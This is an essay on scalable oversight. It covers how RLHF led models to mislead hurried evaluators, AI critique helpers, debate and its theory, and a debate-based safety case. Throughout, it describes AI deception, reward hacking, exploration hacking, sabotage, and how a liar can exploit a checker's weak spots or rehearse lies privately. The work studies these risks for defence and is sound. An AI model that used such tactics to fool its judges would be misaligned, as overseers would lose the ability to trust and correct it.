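# Helping humans not be fooled by AI: why detection must be easier than deception

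## Why help for human judges must make lies easier to catch than to tell

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it relies on human judgment. People rate an AI's output, and training pushes the AI towards the kind of output they approved. But once the output is too long or too technical for people to check, their approval stops tracking its quality. Scalable oversight is the term for methods that could let a weaker judge evaluate a more capable AI.

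One such method gives the judge an AI helper. The judge is the person or weaker AI who decides whether to accept an answer or a piece of work. The helper's task is to show the judge where another AI's work is wrong or misleading. The deceiver is a person or AI trying to make the judge believe something false, either through false statements or through misleading true ones. The helper is worth having only if exposing a deception is easier than carrying one out. This must be true in nearly every case, not just on average, because of how developers train these systems.

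### How approval comes apart from correctness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people rating a sample of a language model's outputs, or picking the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds of trial and error so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

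*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three scores that are easy to confuse. The first is correctness, which developers want. Experts with unlimited time could establish it, but hiring them at scale would be too expensive. The second is the judgment of people working under time limits, which developers collect. The third is a reward model's imitation of those judgments, and the language model trains only on this one.

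People in a hurry overlook subtle mistakes and favor answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their judgments learns the same biases. Suppose a question is so hard that a model gets it right only half the time, but it can write a decent case for either answer. The model may be unable to become more accurate, but it can probably learn to argue more persuasively, which would raise its score just the same.

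Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Many of the older examples are harmless because anyone who looks at the result rejects it at once. An AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same target for points, and a summarising model trained on a word-overlap score wrote summaries that people could barely read. Human feedback training is more worrying because the flaw in the scoring is a flaw in human judgment, so a trick that works on the reward model may also work on whoever checks the output.

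The essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* gives an example in which a claim is true but the judge regards it as an outrageous taboo, so training rewards the AI for denying it. The essay counts this as deception only if the AI knows the claim is true. It also distinguishes deception from "deceptive alignment", a narrower scenario in which an AI with a secret goal behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it or leave its goal unchanged. If human feedback training rewards false answers of a certain kind more highly, the model will produce more of them, even if it has no secret goal and doesn't know they are false.

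### The 2024 demonstration

Wen and colleagues say that earlier studies deliberately induced models to mislead, by telling them to deceive, fine-tuning them on bad behaviour or building rewards that invited hacking. They wanted to know whether the behaviour would also appear under a standard procedure not designed to produce it.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In a reading task from the QuALITY dataset, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and wrote an argument for it. In a programming task from the APPS benchmark, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average). The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

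For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. They trained one on human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had no such verdicts for programs, so they watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests (2.4 per program) and ran them. So in training, the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This simple reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators correlated with one another (0.63).

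Then people judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Approval rose in all three set-ups. Correctness hardly moved, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 percentage points.

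| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward fitted to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how much more convincing the wrong answers became. After the model's training, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

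Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs after the model was trained than before, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests, so slacking doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, which rules out the effect coming from a few gullible people. In the most useful check, a separate run, the team trained models on actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which points to the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause.

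The trained models misled people in fairly ordinary ways. Before training, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves, starting with one answer and ending with the other, or cited evidence that made no sense. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence looked plausible, with statistics and named studies. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled control flow, and they no longer made the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. The evaluators therefore relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program had failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

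Three minutes is little time for a passage of that length, and the evaluators already misjudged about four in ten reading questions before any training, so the reading result describes people near the limit of what they could check. That limits the result less than it seems to, because scalable oversight has to work for people in that position. The programming evaluators made fewer errors at the start and had tools, but their error rate still rose by 14 points. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, evaluators of roughly one skill level, and yes-or-no verdicts. More skilled judges or more detailed feedback might give better results.

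They also tried to catch the programming model trained with human feedback by using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, at spotting bad code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with human feedback, the probe did little better than guessing. This model may have no internal record that its programs are wrong, in which case a probe for dishonesty has nothing to find. Either way, detecting deception that researchers planted is poor evidence that a probe can detect deception that arises unintentionally in training.

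### Adding a helper

Unaided judges can get worse at judging as training goes on, and the helper is meant to correct this. The need for one became pressing when Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed handing alignment research itself to AI in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment might be beyond humans' ability to find, so people should instead aim to build an AI aligned well enough to help find better solutions. People would still have to judge its research. Leike hoped they could, on the grounds that evaluating work is often easier than producing it, much as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one.

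Readers of the essay immediately saw that if developers select for research that looks promising to a reviewer, they also select for research that fools the reviewer. One person replied that assistance with evaluation could help reviewers avoid being fooled, for example in a debate where an opponent points out the trick, but added that nobody knew how well this would work, or for how long once training pushed against it.

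A former member of OpenAI's alignment team, who writes as William_S and was there from 2021 to 2024, describes work on one form of such assistance, called critiques, in which language models spot mistakes made by other language models. In training, the judge would read the answer and then the helper's criticism of it before giving a verdict, and the reward model would learn from these verdicts. The AI being trained would thus have to win the approval of a judge who had just read what was wrong with its answer.

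With AI help, people have to be better at telling good research from bad than an AI is at getting bad research past them, but they don't have to be able to tell the difference on their own. They can reject a lot of good work, since an AI can always produce more, as long as they don't accept bad work. Wen and colleagues also complain that researchers had mostly not tested critiques, debate and similar aids on subtle, misleading errors.

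### Why a good average is not enough

Any real helper will be better at catching some false answers than others. It might be excellent at checking arithmetic but poor at noticing when a long historical argument leaves out inconvenient sources. Someone testing it would plant false answers across a broad sample of questions and report the share that the helper exposed. But that share may not hold once another AI trains against the helper.

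Training acts on each question separately, not on the average across questions, and makes the answers that score better more likely. Where the helper is strong, misleading answers score badly and become rare. Where it is weak, a misleading answer scores as well as an honest one, and better if the honest answer is unwelcome, full of hedges or hard to find. Misleading answers therefore become concentrated on the questions where the helper is weak. This can happen without any planning by the model, though a model that could plan and had learned where the helper was weak would get there sooner.

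Some invented numbers make the size of the problem plain. Say that for 95% of question types the helper catches a lie 99% of the time, and for the other 5% it catches a lie 10% of the time. Average detection is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9455,

or about 94.6%. Now take an AI that lies only on the weak types. The helper catches it 10% of the time. The 94.6% was a true statement about lies spread evenly over all the question types, and after training the lies are no longer spread evenly.

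A penalty based on the average detection rate can be too small to deter lying where detection is weaker. Suppose a successful lie earns the AI one unit of reward more than honesty, and a failed lie earns it *c* units less. Lying then has a higher expected reward than honesty whenever the chance of success is greater than *c* times the chance of being caught. At 94.6% detection, a penalty of 0.06 units is enough to make honesty the better choice. At 10% detection, the penalty has to be more than 9 units, and developers who looked only at the average would not know they needed one that large.

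The average is also a bad guide to improvement. Raising detection on the strong types from 99% to 99.9% lifts the average to 95.4%, but the AI that lies on the weak types is caught no more often. Raising detection on the weak types from 10% to 50% makes that AI five times as likely to be caught, yet the average rises by only two points.

The argument can fail because training only strengthens answers that the model sometimes produces, so a weak spot that no output touches will go unexploited. It can also fail if the model cannot tell weak types from strong ones, since it has to behave differently on each. Wen and colleagues' programming result is discouraging on this last point. Their model was trained against the two simplest tests in the benchmark, not the evaluators' own, but the habits it formed carried over to the three to five tests that people later wrote. Developers can look for the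 weak types and retrain the helper on them, but much of the disagreement over this whole approach is about whether they can do so faster than new ones appear.

We can at least guess which types of research a helper would be weak on in Leike's plan. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay that builds on the plan, is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods. It calls the rest conceptual alignment research, and expresses hope that the checkable kind can be used to make the conceptual kind safe to automate. A helper could do very well on experiments and proofs, and so have a good average score, but be of little use on arguments about whether the experiments measure the right thing.

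### What happens after a catch

How close the helper must come to catching every lie depends on what happens when it catches one. Suppose it catches every type of lie with 99% probability, and an AI makes up to 100 attempts. If being caught only reduces the AI's reward, the AI keeps trying, and the chance that at least one lie gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the developers instead respond to the first catch by withdrawing the model and rechecking everything it has done, a lie gets through only if the first one does, which has a 1% chance.

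Ordinary training is the 63% case, because a model caught lying gets a low score on that example and then moves on to the next. A lie that gets through earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to repeat it, so we can't expect the rate to stay at 1%.

Withdrawing a model the first time a helper catches it lying works only if a judge can check each of the helper's accusations and find the lie, because helpers also flag honest answers by mistake. If a helper wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an entirely honest AI has the same 63% chance of being flagged at least once over 100 answers. Developers who withdrew a model at every alarm would soon have no models left, and developers who learned to ignore alarms would let lies through again.

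With such a helper, the strict rule is surprisingly effective even when detection is poor. If the helper detects 10% of lies, a single lie gets through 90% of the time, but the chance of twenty in a row getting through is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The rule is therefore much better at stopping schemes that need sustained deceit than schemes that need only one lie. All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, which can overstate how well the helper works. If it has a blind spot for one kind of lie, it will miss the twentieth lie of that kind just as it missed the first.

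### Measuring whether truth pays

All this suggests a different way to test a helper, or any other arrangement for informing a judge. Researchers call such an arrangement a protocol. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning, so each serves as the helper against the other. A formal argument supports the expectation that the honest side will win. In consultancy, a single AI, honest or dishonest, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters have usually compared the two by judge accuracy, which is how often the judge reaches the right answer.

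In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Their example is a protocol in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. This protocol provides no oversight, but the judge would still be highly accurate because current models mostly argue for the correct answer when given the choice (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so over 90% of the time in their trials).

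Their alternative is the agent score difference, or ASD. Run the protocol once with the AI arguing for the true answer, and let p(true) be the probability that the judge then gives to the true answer. Run it again with the AI arguing for the false answer, and let p(false) be the probability that the judge then gives to the false one. Then

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive ASD means the AI scores higher by telling the truth than by lying. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero, as it should be.

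As a demonstration, Sudhir and colleagues used 100 grade-school maths problems with plausible wrong answers. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, judged arguments from stronger models, some of which had a calculator. To avoid infinite logarithms, they reported a variant of the score equal to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. A judge answering alone scored 1.24, and a judge who read one argument from one side, their stand-in for human feedback training, scored 1.23. Consultancy scored lowest, at 0.28 to 0.37, probably because being able to question a persuasive adviser made this judge easier to manipulate than reading a single argument did.

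Debate did modestly better than the judge working alone, but this result comes from one judge model on problems it could mostly solve unaided. The models also argued for false answers because a prompt told them to, and they had not been trained in which lies succeed. Sudhir and colleagues did find that ASD tended to be higher when debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging for debate, but they caution that this trend is not guaranteed to hold for AIs beyond human level.

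Their formula for how an AI responds to the score bears directly on the "nearly every case" argument. They suppose that the AI argues for the true answer with probability

e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)),

where β is small when the AI chases reward closely. At β = 1, consultancy's lowest score of 0.28 gives an AI that sides with the truth 57% of the time, and debate's 1.42 gives 81%. At β = 0.1 even consultancy's score gives 94%. But put a question with an ASD of −0.28 in front of that same AI and it tells the truth 6% of the time. The harder training pushes, the less the size of the score matters and the more its sign does, on each question taken separately.

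An average ASD can be positive even when the ASD is negative on some question types. A protocol with an ASD of 1.4 on 95% of question types and −1 on the rest would average 1.28. That would put it ahead of both the unaided judge and the single argument in the demonstration, yet a well-trained AI would lie on every one of the remaining types. Sudhir and colleagues reported averages, but they name the worst-case score as an important next thing to measure. They point out that one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might be enough for an AI to copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

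## The case that exposing a lie is easier than sustaining it

An AI trained against a judge will drift towards lying wherever lying scores better, so optimists need a reason to expect honesty to score better on nearly every question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) offered one in *AI safety via debate*, which proposed training AIs through debate before a human judge. They based the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

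Both debaters see the question and commit to an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but neither debater has to defend a falsehood, because both can give the same answer. The hope is that well-trained debaters will both tell the truth. After training, users can take the answer and skip the debate.

### Why one flaw is enough

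Suppose Alice gives a false answer. Her opponent Bob is a copy of the same model, so he knows roughly what she knows and argues about as well. Bob chooses where to attack, so Alice needs a defence at every point he might pick. He has to find only one point she can't defend, and the judge has to understand only that point. It matters that Bob is a copy because, as *AI safety via debate* concedes, if Alice were a much stronger debater, she might tell lies that Bob could not refute.

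In one of the paper's examples, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge can't. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue past the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there is no green there. Each new lie has to fit the rest of the picture, and eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to show the judge. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult against people who knew how to play. They left formal trials to later work.

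In competitive debating, a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the other side's points unanswered, but here Bob wins by showing that one of Alice's points is wrong, even if he ignores the rest. Judges would have to apply this rule strictly, because someone persuaded by Alice's best argument may still believe it after Bob shows that another was misleading.

### One path through a tree of arguments

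Alice's possible opening statements, Bob's possible replies to each, and so on form a tree. Fully justifying an answer may take the whole tree. With ten options at each of ten turns, the tree has ten billion paths, and the judge reads one of them. That path is good evidence about the others only if both debaters play well, because then Bob's failure to produce a better reply suggests that he didn't have one.

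Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, is good. But the novice can watch a second copy of AlphaZero try to exploit the move, and can count the score when the game ends.

The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when a debate should end. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge might have felt sure of Bali, then of Alaska, then of Bali again, so the debate has to run until one side has nothing left to add. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would be conceding that Bali beat her first answer, and she would lose.

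### What a weak judge can decide in theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the argument precise. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, doubling the question's length can quadruple the running time. Computer scientists roughly equate polynomial time with what is feasible to compute.

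NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that such a judge can check. Whether a giant sudoku has a solution is in NP, since finding one might take ages but checking a completed grid is quick. With a single adviser, the judge can settle questions in NP. If H(q, x) is the judge's verdict on question q after reading the adviser's evidence x, the answer is yes when

∃x H(q, x),

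meaning that some x exists which makes the judge say yes. Now add an opponent who sees x and replies with y. Alice deserves to win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

meaning that she has some statement x that survives every possible reply. Each extra turn adds another ∃ or ∀, and each is believed to let the judge settle harder questions.

The 2018 theorem covers debates in which the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in such a debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP and is almost certainly much larger, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns. A single adviser has no known short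 proof to offer, because a winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. The theorem's proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem could be written as an alternating string of ∃s and ∀s of this kind.

The paper's best illustration is counting prime numbers, which also works on a small scale. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven.

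- She has to split her total between the numbers below 8 and those from 8 to 15. She says four and three. The four is right, so Bob challenges the three.
- She splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two.
- She says there is one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob challenges 14 to 15.
- She now has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime, and picks 15.

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but whenever a total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, so Bob can keep choosing a false half until one number is left. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 binary digits, but the debate needs only about 100 splits. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

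The theorem covers every question in the class, so it fits the "nearly every case" requirement better than any average would. But it assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy rather than a forecast. In the prime game, Bob has to guess if he can't work out which half is false. A liar could therefore try to make an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw no realistic opponent can find. Later theorems try to rule this out.

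Randomness can also defeat the halving trick. The trick can check a long simulation if each step has only one correct result. But if the steps involve randomness, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. Bob then has no single false step to point to. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem.

### The digit experiment

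Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. Each claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but could not change them.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins, liar may change the claim | Honest side's wins, liar must commit first |
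|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a strict measure, because the honest side had to beat all nine false digits to be credited with an image. But the debaters were search programs rather than trained models, and they tried thousands of continuations per move with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows what happens under near-optimal play, but it does not show whether models would learn to play that way through training.

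The 88.9% figure also obscures the kind of weakness a liar would learn to exploit. Successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn digit, so an honest debater couldn't refute a false 8 by showing the blank patch where an 8 would have a stroke. This was a flaw in the protocol that better debaters could not have overcome.

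### Cross-examination

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance raised the honest side's win rate by more than 14 points with six pixels and by about 25 with four. Cross-examination extends that advantage to everything a debater says. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described it in 2020, after dishonest players exploited ambiguity in debates between humans. A debater could use a word in one sense, then switch to another when challenged later.

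Under cross-examination, Bob can question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. The copy hasn't seen what came after, so it doesn't know which meaning would now help Alice. If its answer contradicts what Alice has said since, Bob shows the judge.

In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) states that debate with cross-examination can answer any question in NEXP, again assuming unbounded debaters and optimal play. NEXP contains PSPACE, and includes questions for which the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. Nobody could read such a proof, but Bob can question separate copies of Alice about different parts of it, and the copies can't coordinate their answers. This catches a liar who is inconsistent, but not one whose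 copies all tell the same false story.

### Is checking work easier than doing it?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike defends at more length his hope that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. He argues that this holds in most fields, so people with AI help should have an advantage over a similarly capable AI whose work they are checking. For example, many people who couldn't build a smartphone can choose between two, and employers judge staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working.

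His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet when two committees considered the same submissions, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. They would agree 62.5% of the time even if each accepted a quarter of papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since persuasive presentation might hide a paper's flaws from both committees.

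Leike's further argument is harder to dismiss. If nobody could tell good alignment research from bad, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and purely human research would be stuck too. The reply is that human researchers aren't usually trained for thousands of rounds on whatever gets past a reviewer.

He also gives good counterexamples. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in the bottle, and many poor products are sold. More seriously, he accepts that work designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If reviewers suspect that code is dangerous, they can't safely run it, and rewriting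 it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. A helper has to evaluate work designed to fool it, and we can learn little about that task from smartphones and job appraisals.

### Measuring help from AI critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early measurement of how much AI critiques help people find flaws. They trained language models to critique summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. People looked for flaws in the summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on screen. Human writers produced some of the summaries and deliberately hid a flaw in each.

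| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which reviewers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |

Overall, people with help reported about 50% more flaws. The share of valid reports held steady, which suggests that people weren't simply accepting whatever the model produced. The people who wrote the misleading summaries did the checking. Still, participants missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the task was easy enough to take them at most about ten minutes.

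Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model can generate an answer, recognise that an answer is flawed, and explain the flaw. If a model recognises flaws better than it avoids them, checking its own answers will improve them. If it recognises flaws that it can't explain, then as a helper it may detect a misleading answer but have nothing useful to show the judge.

To compare the abilities on one scale, they drew two answers to the same question and kept one. They measured recognition by keeping the answer the model rated less likely to be flawed, and explanation by keeping the one whose critique a person found less damaging. Both methods usually beat picking an answer at random, as optimists would predict. But recognition did better than explanation on summaries, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Recognition also did better on a logic task, while explanation did better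 on addition and reading comprehension.

The cause of the difference is unclear. A model might recognise a bad summary from a careless author's writing style without spotting any particular mistake. Leike found the difference surprisingly small and said that people who later tried to demonstrate it cleanly had struggled, though he was worried that it didn't shrink with scale.

In the most encouraging result, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues said they had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. They had trained their models to imitate human examples, so training had not rewarded the summary-writer for getting past the critic. They didn't know whether the trend would continue if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

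By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall, but his optimism rested less on this kind of evidence. In *Alignment is not solved*, he credits better behaviour in automated audits of new models. He reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear way to score the answer, even though scalable oversight research at Anthropic, where he now works, had focused on them for much of 2025. His team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their methods have little to add. He thinks alignment research can get a long way on work with measurable results, so he needs less from a helper.

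### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute present the most complete recent version of the debate argument. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting, and they mark the gaps where the evidence doesn't yet exist. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent doing AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage through false results.

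The argument assumes that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to a different policy. Irving and colleagues had already described how this might fail. Both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might withhold a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees here.

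They then need honesty to follow from equilibrium, with the system wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. Some of the theory does not establish this. Google DeepMind researchers who favour debate point out that the theorems often show that honesty is a winning move but not that it is the only one, and that reinforcement learning may not settle at the equilibrium in practice. For instance, a debater with the right answer might win just as often with a bad argument for it as with a good one, and training would then not favour the good argument. Buhl and colleagues ask for a bound that holds in every approximate equilibrium, which would close the first of these gaps if someone could prove it.

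Buhl and colleagues argue for the bound using an imaginary computation that expands the entire tree of arguments and has a judge assess every path. A short debate has to reach nearly the same result, so obfuscated arguments must not win. The sketch uses a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one AI breaks its claim into subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. This protocol lacks cross-examination, so a debater might still define a term differently in different subclaims. The full computation also has to be right, and that depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out in training, but shared biases won't. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

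The developers keep training the agent while it works so that its error rate doesn't rise. They use debates to assess all of its answers and actions, with the same rewards as before. A checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

Finally, the setting must be one where a few errors can't do serious damage. In the sketch, this condition addresses the demand that detection work in nearly every case. Buhl and colleagues allow that the surviving errors may be exactly the ones judges can't catch, and treat each as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. Safety then depends on how many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 2,000 actions before a reset and successful sabotage needs at least ten bad ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, we expect two bad actions, well short of ten, but at 1% we expect twenty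 and the argument fails.

This is a sensible way to deal with lies concentrated where the helper is weak, because it doesn't require the lies to be spread out, but it does require their total to stay small. If judges share a blind spot that covers 5% of the agent's decisions, training can push the error rate towards 5%, and more training on the same judges' verdicts won't reduce it. Counting bad actions separately for each run also assumes that runs can't coordinate. Copies of one model might make the same misleading choice every time without communicating, and a paper can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

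*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. It contrasts them with practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to trace and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, rather than to justify deployment once the system is built. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which shapes both training and the data centre, but a developer following the sketch would still have to find the hazards it doesn't cover.

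Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques are enough to turn their sketch into a strong alignment argument. Two of its premises also fail where one error could be catastrophic, because no number of mistakes is safe and developers can't wait for a mistake before retraining. They suggest having the AI propose many actions to choose from, and running debates on them before it carries any out. They expect this to help but not to solve the problem completely. In the nearer term, they hope to use early systems, in settings where errors are survivable, to do the alignment research that later systems will need.

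## The case that a capable deceiver will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for over two decades. He doubts that people can get AI to do their "alignment homework". He argues that machine learning can usually train a system to solve a problem when people can recognise a solution. But if they can't tell good alignment research from bad, the AI will learn to produce whatever they accept.

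Yudkowsky's example is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much AI safety research. Suppose that in 2020 it wanted an AI that would honestly say whether the foundation's forecast of human-level AI around 2050 came from following others without good reason. The foundation holds essay contests to learn what it is getting wrong, but its judges keep awarding prizes to people who say the risk is even smaller than it thinks. An AI trained on those decisions would write reassuring essays. He adds that his own institute would face the same problem.

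One reply is that people could train an AI to revise its views in light of evidence as the most reasonable people do, then let it think for far longer than any person could. They wouldn't need to grade its conclusions. Each AI would oversee a slightly more capable successor, so no overseer would be far less capable than the AI it oversees. Yudkowsky compared this to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140, and expecting honest reports at the end. The reply depends on the first AI in the chain not faking its good behaviour. Its defenders accept this and think detecting such fakery is the main problem left for humans.

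A helper is supposed to make the reviewers better, and the pessimists have several reasons to think that it won't help enough.

### The deceiver chooses the lie

In the argument for debate, Bob chooses where to attack, so Alice has to defend every point. But Alice first chooses which false answer to give and how to argue for it, and she needs only one misleading case that survives every reply. Bob therefore needs a good reply to every misleading case she could make. The PSPACE theorem guarantees that he has one when the debaters are ideal and the judge is suitable, but nobody has shown this for human judges and the questions they care about.

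Alice can also test her arguments on an imagined Bob before using one. Suppose that only 1% of the false arguments she can think of would get past him (an invented figure). If she drafts and tests 500, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A rule that withdraws a model the first time a helper catches it lying would do little to deter her, because her 495 or so failures happen in private. Training can search for successful false arguments in a similar way, although developers can see those failures.

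Optimists answer that Bob is a copy of Alice and so can rehearse too, but this is an assumption about how training will turn out. They also point out that a saboteur usually wants a particular effect, and that finding a bug that has this effect and survives both testing and review is much harder than finding any bug at all. There is some evidence for this, since software companies employ careless and occasionally hostile programmers and still get usable software by reviewing code, testing it and firing people. But those reviewers are about as skilled as the people they review, and even they can't easily confirm that a program is free of bugs.

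In *Truth and Advantage*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives a reason to expect a capable AI to find the weak spots. He argues that when deceiving its operators would help an AI reach a goal, that is a fact about the world rather than about the AI. Developers can make the fact false, stop the AI from noticing it, or stop the AI from taking advantage of it. Soares thinks it is hard to stop the AI from noticing because truths are connected. An AI trained on flat-earth tracts might still work out the Earth's circumference from shadows in two Egyptian cities, as Eratosthenes did. He expects it to be hard to stop the AI from taking advantage of the fact for similar reasons, though he admits he offers little defence of the analogy.

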